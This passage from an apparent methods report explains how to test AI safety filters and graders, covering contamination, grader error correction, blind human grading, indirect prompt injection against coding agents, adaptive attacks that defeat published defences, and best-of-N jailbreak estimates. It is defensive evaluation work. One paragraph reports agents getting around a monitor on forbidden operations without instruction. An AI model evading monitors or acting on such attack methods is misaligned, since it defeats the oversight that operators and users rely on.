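Qwen3Guard's drop is real. LlamaGuard's nearly disappears, because most of its correct answers on the public set came from letting harmless prompts through.

Qwen3Guard may have done worse because the prompts were new or because they were harder. Many of the public prompts are blunt, while the new ones present harmful requests as business or research. The author also chose attack styles he expected to succeed, which he acknowledges as a possible bias. He suspects that some filters had been trained on the public prompts but says he can't prove it.

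The BELLS project tests filters and is run by people who do not sell them. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) describes its test set of 990 plain prompts and more than 5,000 disguised ones. The paper compares five specialised filters with general language models that were simply asked whether each prompt was harmful. LLM Guard detected none of the plain harmful prompts in nine of 11 categories, while GPT-4 detected at least 70% in ten of the 11. Part of this gap arose because LLM Guard, like Prompt Guard, was specialised in spotting disguises rather than harmful topics. A customer who relied on either filter alone would still have had little protection against direct harmful requests.

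The successor, BELLS-O, covered 33 systems and partly reversed the finding. On plain harmful requests, the best specialised filters now matched the best general models. Qwen3Guard led, blocking 94.9% of 1,100 harmful prompts and none of 300 harmless ones. This is the same model that did so badly on the 145 new prompts, though in a stricter setting. Waibl and colleagues wrote or generated more than half of the harmful prompts, so many were also new to the filter, but they kept only unambiguous requests. The contrast suggests that this filter handles new topics and phrasing much better than new ways of disguising a request.

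On disguised prompts, Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate, 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests in the same disguises. These false alarms probably matter little for some of the encodings in the test, which harmless users rarely use. They matter more for role-play, hypothetical questions and less widely spoken languages, which BELLS-O also treats as disguises, because many people use these for ordinary reasons.

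Xin and colleagues were more optimistic. They ran ten published attacks against several language models and found that at least one of six filters could detect nearly all of them. They concluded that earlier studies, which had tested models without filters, may have overestimated the danger.

"At least one of six" is a lenient standard, because an attack counts as caught if any of the six filters flags it. One of them, PromptGuard, also flagged all 417 harmless prompts. But the result doesn't depend on PromptGuard alone. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used as a filter, generally let through fewer than 10% of the attack prompts and flagged 14% of the harmless ones. LlamaGuard flagged only 6% of the harmless prompts, but it let through 48% of the prompts from one attack on GPT-4o.

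This evidence is compatible with Qwen3Guard's failure on new disguises. The ten attacks were already public, and most of their inventors designed them to defeat a model with no filter. A filter can be good at catching such attacks and still miss ones that are new to it or that an attacker has adapted to it.

### Distance from real traffic

A developer could check its test prompts by comparing them with what people really send. Kaur compared two attack benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. One method compared the words in the prompts, giving more weight to rare ones, and the other compared numerical representations of their meaning. The benchmark prompts had a similarity to one another of 0.18 by the first method and 0.19 by the second. Their similarity to the real queries was 0.057 and 0.055, less than a third as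 high.

The gap is weak evidence about attackers, because the real queries are a sample of ordinary use. Most people ask chatbots for help with tasks such as homework and code, and a good collection of attacks should look different. Kaur points out that a benchmark could be far from ordinary queries and close to real attacks, as its designers intend. That is hard to check without a large public collection of real attacks.

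Kaur also describes the two benchmarks as partly redundant, which seems inconsistent with the measurements. On two other measures, the benchmarks were 0.014 to 0.022 apart, about as far as they were from real traffic (0.014 to 0.020). A developer could make better use of such comparisons by checking whether the harmless prompts in its test resemble what its users ask.

### Keeping the test separate from the filter

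A developer should split its prompts by attack family before it trains or tunes anything. If the hypothetical developer divides its 50 prompts at random, all five ideas will almost certainly end up on both sides, and the test will measure whether the filter recognises new wordings of old ideas. The choice of split made a large difference in Fomin's results. The classifier detected 71.1% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench when either was left out of training but the other stayed in, and 44.6% when both were left out.

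A family split also shows how few ideas a test set contains. If the invented developer reserves two of its five ideas for testing, it has 20 test prompts. But if all wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, those prompts amount to only two trials. Even a clean result would then leave an upper bound of 78% on the filter's failure rate, so the developer needs many more ideas.

Next, the developer should freeze the filter. It should record the filter's version, its threshold, the exact instructions and any outside model that the filter depends on. Models that another company hosts can change without notice. Marshall and colleagues tested four models in May 2026 and again on July 2, with the same prompts and grading. These are the shares of harmful biology prompts that each model or its built-in filters refused:

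| Model | May | July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

A developer whose filter used one of the last three could have tuned it on one system and tested it on another. If the provider doesn't offer a fixed version, the developer should at least run the whole test within a short period and publish the dates.

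Once the filter is frozen, the developer should register its test plan, which means recording it where any later change would be noticed. Kaur would include the kinds of harm, the smallest failure rate the test should detect, how prompts will be sampled, and which results would lead to release or delay. The developer should also name the grader and specify how unreadable responses will be counted. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting format for AI tests, calls for a plan registered before the test is built, so that it also covers the choice of items.

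*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes one way to lock a plan. Before collecting data, the researchers put their predictions, pass marks, prompts and scoring scripts in a file and computed its hash, a short code that changes if the file changes. Software recomputed the hash whenever someone changed the project. If they later found a flaw in the plan, the researchers left the original file in place.

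The same method would suit a filter test, because a developer can publish the hash while keeping dangerous prompts secret. Someone else has to hold a copy of the hash, because otherwise the developer could replace both the file and the hash. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, gives full credit only to reports that state whether the developer registered its interpretation of possible results, either publicly or with a credible third party. Few developers do anything similar. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which registered its own plan, calls the practice "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation".

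Registration does not widen the range of attacks, so outsiders should write the test items. They should also keep custody of the items, because a developer that has them can tune the next version of the filter on them. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep such collections under controlled access. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the group behind BioTIER gives its prompts only to AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers who request them.

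The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for Beam, a language model, on BioTIER, a set of prompts that Beam's developer did not write. Beam refused 62.9% of the prompts about catastrophic harm and 67.3% of those about research open to misuse, and responded as expected to 97.2% of the harmless ones. A test set that the developer had tuned Beam to pass would be unlikely to reveal missed requests so plainly. But the developer ran this test itself, so it has now seen the prompts. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a content-writing system, adopted a sensible rule for this situation. Once the researchers had seen the formal test set, they could not tune a later version of the system on it and then present the set again as independent evidence.

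The outsiders should also write difficult harmless items, which the ProtocolQA test lacked. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote BioTIER's 542 prompts by hand, and each prompt needed consensus approval after three rounds of review. When the user is a member of the public, a model should refuse 398 of the prompts and answer the other 144. Ten of the 24 harmless themes are close to dangerous ones and cover general questions about subjects such as virology and biosafety.

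These items measure false refusals, which a block rate does not count. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the harmful prompts, more than any other model, but it also answered the smallest share of harmless ones, 76.3%. Most of its false refusals were on questions near the boundary. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the opposite problem and refused only 5.6% of the harmful prompts.

BioTIER also partly resolves the ProtocolQA team's puzzle about dual-use questions. It puts 149 of the harmful prompts in a separate group that a model should refuse to answer for the public but may answer for verified researchers. Whether blocking such a question is a mistake therefore depends on who is asking, so a test should specify the user as well as the prompt.

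The benchmark's harmless prompts are generally shorter and less practical than its harmful ones, so a filter that blocked any long, practical question would score better than it should. Other developers can reduce this problem by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic, as Xin and colleagues did for their 417 harmful prompts. However, close pairs are harder to label. One of their harmless prompts is a request for instructions for remotely accessing an ATM, which some people would want a filter to block.

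Finally, the developer should report every version it tried, including the number of instructions, thresholds and training runs, and which prompts it used to choose among them. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) provides a template for researchers to state how many prompt versions they explored in pilot tests and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. Running another version is so easy that readers can't tell how many there were unless the developer reports them. Aligned AI published all five of its instructions with their results. If it had published only the last, readers would have seen that the filter blocked all 128 questions, but would not have known that a slightly different instruction had blocked 64%.

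## Checking the grader

After running its test, the developer has to decide which attempts were bypasses. If the filter's log records that it stopped a message, that attempt was not a bypass. For every other attempt, a person or a model has to judge whether what the user received was harmful. If the hypothetical developer's log records 50 blocks, that result doesn't depend on a grader. But if the staff counted a prompt as blocked because a grader found the final answer harmless, the 50 could include bypasses the grader missed.

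### What each kind of grader gets wrong

Human raters are the usual standard, but they are slow, sometimes disagree, and can lack the expertise to tell a working chemical synthesis from a plausible wrong one. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* uses a set of 400 responses that three people had each sorted into failed, partly successful and successful attacks. Their agreement was 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

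The simplest automatic grader checks each answer against a list of refusal phrases. It counts useless answers as bypasses when they contain none of those phrases, and it misses harmful answers that begin with an apology. Classifiers trained to detect toxic language can flag insults that don't help an attacker and miss dangerous instructions written in neutral prose.

Most current tests use either a classifier trained on human-labelled answers to harmful requests or a general language model prompted to grade them. The same study compared six graders of these two types. The best, JADES, splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed attacks in one human-labelled set as successful, and 3.9% in another. Graders that used a single overall verdict from a model did worse.

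One grader, from the benchmark JailbreakBench, was tested on 330 responses, 73 of which people had judged to be successful attacks. Its published scores imply that it flagged about 85 responses, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 successful attacks. It would therefore have reported a success rate of 26%, close to the 22% based on human judgments, because its errors mostly cancelled out. They would not cancel out in a test with few successful attacks, where the grader would have few to miss but could still wrongly flag many failed ones.

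### Correcting the reported rate

A grader's sensitivity is the share of real bypasses that it reports as bypasses. Its specificity is the share of other attempts that it correctly reports as failures. The observed bypass rate mixes real bypasses that the grader catches with false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

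true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for tests graded by language models.

Suppose 1% of 10,000 attempts are real bypasses, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. It catches 90 of the 100 bypasses and wrongly flags 198 of the 9,900 failed attempts. The measured bypass rate is then 2.9% (288 of 10,000), and about two-thirds of the flagged attempts are false positives. Correcting for the grader's sensitivity and specificity recovers the true rate, (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 1%.

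This grader overstates true bypass rates below about 17% and understates higher ones. A good filter's bypass rate should be far below 17%, so most grading errors will make the filter look worse than it is. If the grader flags only 1% of attempts, the formula gives a negative rate, which means false alarms alone could explain every flag.

Missed bypasses matter more when a test reports none. If the hypothetical developer's grader catches only 70% of bypasses, the upper bound on the bypass rate after 50 attempts with no reported bypass rises from 5.8% to about 8.3% (5.8% divided by 0.7).

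For *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, one person labelled 618 responses without seeing the main grader's verdicts. Measured against those labels, the grader's sensitivity was 69%, so it missed about 31% of the responses it should have flagged. Its sensitivity over the whole test was probably higher, because the sample deliberately included many responses that the grader had found difficult.

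### Four graders on 596 responses

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested one trained classifier and three small prompted models on the same 596 responses to harmful requests. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao used the majority label. The prompted models had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether each response complied with the request.

Gao reports sensitivity and precision (the share of flagged responses that are harmful). The published counts imply that about 270 of the responses (45%) were harmful, which lets us calculate the last two columns.

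| Grader | Sensitivity | Precision | Specificity | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 83.5% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 64.8% | 81.0% | 87% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 17.4% | 94.0% | 99% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 5.9% | 88.9% | 99% | 3% |

The classifier caught nearly all the harmful responses but flagged many harmless ones. Most of the prompted models instead missed many harmful responses. A developer who graded with Qwen2.5-3B could report a 3% success rate for attacks that succeeded 45% of the time.

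Gao suggests correcting the classifier's figure by multiplying the reported rate by its precision. On these responses that gives 44%, close to the true rate. But precision depends on how common bypasses are. At a true rate of 1%, the same classifier would report about 17%, and multiplying by the precision found on these responses, 0.835, would give 14%. The Rogan-Gladen formula would give 1% if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

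Gao also added harmless text around responses that each grader had correctly flagged, leaving the harmful content intact. At least one addition changed the verdict on 57% to 100% of those responses for the prompted models, compared with 3.4% for the classifier. But an attacker who could read the classifier's internal parameters changed 21 of 30 verdicts.

Gao concludes that a trained classifier is the better choice, but the evidence is limited. The 596 responses came from the set that HarmBench's makers had used to validate this classifier, and Gao tried only small models with a single untuned prompt. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, two structured methods that used a larger prompted model agreed with people more often than the HarmBench classifier did.

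One-word verdicts may contribute to grading errors. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) reports that eight graders' estimates of the success rate on the same responses ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. Several small grader models labelled harmful answers as evasive, leaving the compliance category almost empty. A developer can catch this fault without human labels by counting how often the grader uses each category.

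### Noise from graders and from other stages

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue that grading is one of several sources of error that can add up. When they ran one attack on a small Llama model with several reasonable software settings, the attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. In another experiment, mishandling an invisible whitespace character reduced the measured success rate from 91% to 63%.

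In a study of grading, two popular graders scored about 5.27 million responses from ten attacks on 25 models. The attack success rates from the two graders differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. Without human labels, the comparison doesn't show which grader was right. But if the gap varies from model to model, at least one grader must be biased towards some models.

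Their clearest example compares OpenAI's o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful prompts. With automatic grading, o1 responded safely to 87.5% and Claude to 78.9%, a significant difference (*p* = 0.004). With human grading, the rates were 92% and 90%, which did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.38). The *p*-values are approximate because Beyer and colleagues estimated the automatic scores by measuring a published chart and used a test for separate samples, although both models had received the same prompts. Still, the gap shrank from nearly nine percentage points to two.

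Grading errors also accumulate when an attacker gets many attempts. A grader with 98% specificity has an 87% chance of wrongly reporting at least one success in 100 failed attempts. Beyer and colleagues therefore advise checking reported successes by hand, and checking about 100 responses for every new attack or defence. Checking 100 responses is enough to find a badly broken grader, but leaves a lot of uncertainty about a decent one. If the grader wrongly flags two of 100 failures, the 95% interval for its false alarm rate runs from 0.2% to 7.0%.

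The paper also gives arguments against its own position. Language is ambiguous, so a fully objective measure of harm may be the wrong goal. Steadily improving automatic graders may be the only practical approach at scale. Small tests need few resources and let researchers try ideas quickly. Image generation advanced rapidly even though its standard measures were biased and did not match human perception.

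These are good reasons for researchers to keep using imperfect graders to find promising defences. They don't justify a developer using one to support a claimed bypass rate below 1%, because a grader with 98% specificity would give a measured rate of 2% even for a perfect filter.

### Combining human and machine grades

A developer can use a small number of human grades to correct many machine grades. Arawjo does this with prediction-powered inference, which estimates the machine's bias from a random sample that people also grade. Suppose a machine marks 10% of 2,000 attempts as bypasses. In a random sample of 200 of them, it marks 11% as bypasses and people mark 7%. The machine is four points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for the full test is 6%. The confidence interval must include the uncertainty in that correction. A refined version of the method gives the machine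 grades less weight when they are less informative.

The benefit depends on *ρ*, the correlation between human and machine grades. With *h* human grades among *N* attempts, the result is about as precise as one from

*h* / (1 − *ρ*² × (1 − *h*/*N*))

human grades alone. With 30 human grades, 300 attempts and a *ρ*² of 0.4, that comes to 47.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system or condition, and sets 15 as the minimum. People should label a random sample, and the developer should tune the grader on different data. Machine grades are worthwhile when *ρ*² is 0.4 or more, and add almost nothing when it is below 0.2.

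The correction is necessary even when people and machines appear to agree well. Arawjo used 860 student essays on four topics. Trained raters' scores did not differ significantly between topics (*p* = 0.47). A panel of six language models reached what is conventionally called "substantial agreement" with the raters, but its uncorrected scores did differ significantly between topics (*p* = 0.0002). After correction with 30 human-scored essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (*p* = 0.31).

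Thirty labels are too few for a filter that rarely fails. At a bypass rate of 1%, a random sample of 30 has a 74% chance of containing no bypasses, so it usually can't show how many bypasses the grader misses. The two sets of grades may also agree perfectly, in which case the software would treat the grader as perfect. Arawjo suggests then adding two made-up items to the sample, one false positive and one false negative, and disclosing them.

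Rare bypasses also make machine grades less useful. At a 1% bypass rate, the grader from the earlier example (90% sensitivity, 98% specificity) has a *ρ*² of only about 0.27. Estimating the bypass rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 human grades, or about 1,100 if prediction-powered inference combines them with unlimited machine grades. The Rogan-Gladen correction would need about 3,800 human-labelled failures just to measure the specificity precisely enough. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples.

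*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of certifying that a failure rate is below a limit. Its method calculates the failure rate that the grader would report for a filter exactly at the limit, then sets the pass mark lower to allow for uncertainty about the grader's errors. For a 1% limit and the same grader, the reported rate would be 2.9%. If the developer has measured the grader's specificity on only 100 examples, the pass mark falls to about 0.6%. Even a perfect filter would probably fail, because the grader would wrongly flag about 2% of the filter's results.

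Having people read every response that the grader flags, plus a random sample of the rest, is more efficient. In the test with 10,000 attempts, reading the 288 flagged responses removes all 198 false alarms. The random sample gives an upper bound on how many bypasses the grader missed. If people read 300 unflagged responses and find no bypasses, they can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the unflagged responses are bypasses.

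The developer can also measure sensitivity directly by running its attacks with the filter off and having people identify the harmful answers. If the grader catches 30 out of 30, its sensitivity is at least 90%, with 95% confidence. This assumes the grader would do equally well on answers that get past the filter. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how error rates measured on one system can distort results when applied to another. On biology questions, one grader's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for one model's answers and 1.38 for another's, where 1 means no better than chance. Using the same error rates for different models could even reverse which appeared more accurate.

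The invented developer has only 50 responses, so people can simply read them all.

### When the filter and the grader share a model

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Know Thy Judge* that the same kinds of model serve as graders in tests and as filters in live systems. When a developer uses one model for both jobs, the grader may overlook the same harmful answers as the filter.

Suppose a filter misses 5% of harmful answers and the grader misses 10%. If their errors are unrelated, the grader will catch nine in ten of the filter's misses. But if the grader misses every harmful answer that the filter misses, the test will report no bypasses. The grader's overall sensitivity is 90% in both cases, so the developer has to measure its sensitivity on the answers that the filter missed.

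Grading with a different model reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares graders with human-verified labels and reports that they tend to fail on the same responses. When all the other graders were wrong about a response, the remaining one was much less accurate than usual, so combining graders did not solve the problem. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) found that panels of models were more reliable than single models, but features such as apologetic wording still swayed their judgments.

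A filter and a grader from the same developer can make the same errors even if they use different models. If the developer bases both on a written policy that omits a kind of harm, neither will be designed to detect it. The developer also benefits from lenient grading of borderline answers.

The remedy is blind double grading. Two people grade each response without knowing which filter or version produced it, or how the automatic grader or the other person graded it. Ideally, neither helped build the filter. A third person settles disagreements, and the developer reports how often the first two agreed. Mixing in some known bypasses shows whether the graders are paying attention.

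Gao used a version of this procedure to check that the added text had left the harmful content intact. Two people first graded 12 responses known to be harmful; one caught all 12 and the other caught 11. They then independently graded 80 responses and agreed on 75. All five disputed responses were harmful, and in two of them the added text had misled a grader in the same way it misled the models. A second reader could catch these mistakes, but two people can still make the same mistake, so grading dangerous chemistry or biology also requires someone who knows the subject.

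## Testing against attackers who adapt to the filter

Even with perfect grading, a measured bypass rate is an average over the attacks in the test. Real attackers try several attacks, watch how the system reacts, and keep using whichever one works, rather than choosing at random.

### Average and worst case

Suppose a test draws its prompts from a population of attacks. Let *q*(*a*) be attack *a*'s share of that population, and *s*(*a*) its chance of getting past the filter. The test estimates the average of *s*(*a*) across the population, which is the sum of *q*(*a*) × *s*(*a*) over all attacks, but a determined attacker looks for the attack with the highest *s*(*a*).

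If the average success rate is at most *B*, then each attack's success rate *s*(*a*) is at most *B*/*q*(*a*). After the invented developer's 50 blocked prompts, *B* is 5.8%, so an attack that makes up half of the population succeeds at most 11.6% of the time. For an attack that makes up 5%, the limit is 116%, which rules out nothing. If the staff would never have thought of an attack, its *q*(*a*) is zero, and no number of blocked prompts limits its success rate.

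A filter that always misses one attack idea in 1,000 has an average bypass rate of only 0.1%, but an attacker who finds that idea gets through every time.

Feedback makes an attacker's search much shorter. A combination lock with three dials has 1,000 combinations, so blind guessing takes about 500 tries on average. If each dial clicks at the right digit, 30 tries are enough. A system's responses give an attacker similar feedback when they show that one prompt came closer to succeeding than another. Adaptive attacks use this feedback because the attacker designs or adjusts them against the particular filter under test, whereas static attacks are fixed in advance without reference to the filter.

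### No successes in 720 attempts

The test of Claude Code that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs was careful, but its attacks did not adapt to the filter. Its 72 scenarios were indirect prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other material that the agent reads while working for a user. An attempt succeeded if the agent took an action that would do irreversible harm outside a test, such as sending out private data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, the setting in which the action filter reviews the agent's commands. The upper bound on the success rate is therefore between 0.42% and 4.1%, depending on how strongly repeated runs of a scenario agree.

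Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the test. Anthropic points out that the attacks were therefore new to every tested model. This also means that nobody had adapted the attacks to those models.

Trajectory Labs ran the same scenarios with the automatic review switched off, and on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

| Agent | Success rate, review off | Success rate, review on |
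|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, latest Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Running the attacks without the filter is a positive control, which checks that they can succeed. Against Codex without review, 137 of 720 attempts succeeded, so the attacks work on some agents. Against Claude Code without review, the 0.09% average success rate corresponds to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, if the average covers the same three models. The filter therefore had only about two successes to prevent. If it had no effect, both successes would still have fallen in the unfiltered runs about one time in four. The test is good evidence that these Claude models resist the 72 scenarios, but it provides almost no evidence about the filter.

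Anthropic learned more about the filter from a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of attacks that got past the filter. Anthropic then improved the filter, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. On a second set of attacks, which Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

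The results on the second set show that Anthropic had not merely fitted the filter to the attacks it was given. But both versions were tested on the same attacks, so Apollo had apparently chosen them before Anthropic improved the filter. The 7% therefore does not measure how the new version would do against an attacker who had studied it.

### Three or four successes in five

On August 26, 2026, twelve days after Anthropic began making auto mode the default, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on it. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the attack made Claude Opus 5 execute an attacker's code in three of five runs. Two configurations of a second version succeeded in three of five runs and four of five runs. The two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the success rate is 15% to 95% for three successes in five, and 28% to 99%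 for four. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* quotes Rehberger describing the results as "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive".

Even with samples of five, luck doesn't explain the difference from Trajectory Labs' result, because 15% is still well above 4.1%. Trajectory Labs estimated the average success rate of 72 attacks prepared against another model, while Rehberger measured how reliably one finished attack, not among those 72, worked on the product he had built it for. If Trajectory Labs had included his attack as a 73rd scenario and it had succeeded 60% of the time, the average would still have been only 0.8%.

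Rehberger published the attack because it worked, so his percentages don't estimate how often attackers succeed in general. They come from five runs of the finished attack, so they also don't show how many earlier versions failed.

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report without treating the attack as a vulnerability. In his paraphrase, the company said that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee. The company does not expect the classifier to catch determined attacks whose steps each look harmless. For real protection, it relies on isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and restricting its network access.

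Rehberger thinks Anthropic sent a mixed message by publicising a 0% success rate while treating his attack as out of scope. Crosley considers Anthropic's response honest, but argues that the company should never have marketed the 0% as a property of the product. Crosley's reading is better, because the figure is correct for the 72 scenarios but a customer could easily think it covers determined attackers, a claim Anthropic disowns in its response.

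In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude noticed the intrusion and tried to stop the malicious program, but the filter blocked the attempt. An ordinary test of false refusals would miss this error, because Claude issues this harmless command only after an attack has succeeded.

In early September, Anthropic narrowed what auto mode approves on its own. Crosley points out that Anthropic did not claim in the release notes that the changes would have stopped Rehberger's attack. Rerunning the original attack would show whether they stop it, but not whether Rehberger could adapt it to the new version.

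The agent itself can also adapt. Crosley describes a benchmark from September 2026 with 50 tasks, each requiring an operation that a monitor forbids. Nobody attacked the agents or told them to evade the monitor. Given three tries at each task, they still got around it in up to 88% of cases.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adaptive attacks also defeat defences other than Anthropic's. It covered 12 defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign, for example, had a reported rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of fixed attacks. When Nasr and colleagues ran AgentDojo's attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, they saw success rates as low as 1%. They then used automated attacks that adapted to each defence.

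| Defence | Approach | Success rate of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety instruction | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
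| Protect AI | Filter | over 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | over 90% |
| Model Armor | Filter | over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Detector with a hidden check | over 80% |
| MELON | Detector with a hidden check | 76% |

Data Sentinel's figure measures how accurately the model carried out the attacker's task instead of the user's. MELON's figure rises to 95% when the attacker knows how the defence works.

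Part of the gap between 2% and 96% comes from the number of attempts rather than from adaptation. For one of the automated methods, Nasr and colleagues allowed 32 sessions of five rounds for each test item, or 160 attempts, while a fixed attack usually gets one. The two rates therefore measure different things, and comparing them directly would repeat the mistake that Chouldechova and colleagues found in earlier work. Still, a developer who claims that determined attackers will fail has to account for attackers who try 160 times.

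The attackers also had advantages that outsiders may lack. The search against the four filters used each filter's confidence score, whereas a deployed filter may reveal only that it blocked something. Nasr and colleagues also assumed plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether the defences could fail. Their rates therefore refute claims of robustness but do not measure how much effort an attack would take.

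An automated search for attacks that maximise a grader's score may also find answers that the grader wrongly counts as harmful, so Nasr and colleagues checked all the attacks by hand.

They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges covering a range of defences, models and tasks. The participants beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. On a selected subset of challenges, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the humans collectively succeeded 100% of the time. The comparison favours the humans because a challenge counted as beaten if any one of hundreds of people beat it, but it still shows that a failed automated search is weak evidence that people would fail.

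Nasr and colleagues still regard filters as useful, both as a cheap way to stop unsophisticated attackers and as one part of a larger defence.

### When adaptation does not help

An adaptive attack can do worse than a static one. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the two at Google DeepMind in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. They first optimised three automated attacks against Gemini 2.0 with no defence and tried the resulting static attacks on eight defences. They then optimised each attack against each defence. The adaptive version did worse than the static one in eight of the 24 pairings and at least as well in the other 16.

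Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences made the adaptive attack's search less effective by giving it a noisy signal, without making the system any safer. Attacks prepared on the undefended model still worked. A developer should therefore run both kinds of attack and report the higher success rate, because a failed adaptive attack may only mean that the search was poor.

The same team shows that attacks made for an older model can be a misleading test of a newer one. Of 1,799 prompts with attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0, 92% succeeded against that model, but only 18% succeeded against Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist such attacks. New attacks optimised against Gemini 2.5 then succeeded 53.6% of the time in a scenario with emails and 94.6% in one with calendar events. The 1,799 prompts covered other tools, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but Shi and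 colleagues write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had stopped at 18%. Trajectory Labs used attacks made for Opus 4.7 and did not go on to optimise new ones against the system it was testing.

Adaptive attacks don't always succeed. A warning in the prompt not to reveal private information limited the strongest adaptive attack to a 10.8% success rate on Gemini 2.0. Combined with Gemini 2.5's training, the warning reduced the attack's success rate in the calendar scenario to 6.2%, from 94.6% without the warning. Shi and colleagues caution that the warning may be suited to their simple set-up, in which an attack needs only one extra action from the agent. It would also hinder users who want the agent to share private information.

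### Many tries at one request

Attackers who learn nothing from their failures can still succeed by trying many times. The published results for DATDP, the filter that asks a language model to judge each prompt repeatedly, allow an estimate of how often such attackers succeed.

Armstrong and colleagues found that 3.4% of their randomly altered prompts worked against the unfiltered Llama model. The Llama version of DATDP missed two of a sample of 1,000 successful prompts. The chance that a random alteration gets past both the model and the filter is then 0.034 × 0.002, or about one in 15,000. An attacker who tries 10,000 alterations has a 49% chance of at least one bypass.

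This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on two missed prompts. The 95% interval for the filter's miss rate runs from 0.02% to 0.72%, so the chance of a bypass in 10,000 tries could be anywhere from 8% to 91%.

It also assumes that all requests are equally easy to disguise. Suppose instead that only one request in ten can get past the filter, and that those requests do so at ten times the average rate. After 10,000 tries at every request, nearly all of the vulnerable ones would have produced a bypass. The average chance of success would be about 10% instead of 49%, but an attacker who wanted an answer to one of the vulnerable requests would almost certainly get it.

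Nearly all of the 10,000 tries would fail, and many would trigger the filter. A developer can limit or ban accounts that repeatedly trigger it. If the developer's security claim depends on these limits or bans, the test should include them.

### Predicting success with a larger budget

Testing every request 10,000 times takes a lot of compute. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to extrapolate from fewer tries. Like the beta-binomial model for reworded prompts, the method draws each request's chance of success per try from a beta distribution, here with parameters *α* and *β*.

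The evaluator makes *n* tries at each request, counts the successes, and finds the values of *α* and *β* that make those counts most likely. Let *A*(*n*) be the share of requests with at least one success in *n* tries. The prediction for a larger number of tries, *N*, is

*A*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *A*(*n*)) × (*n*/*N*)^*α*

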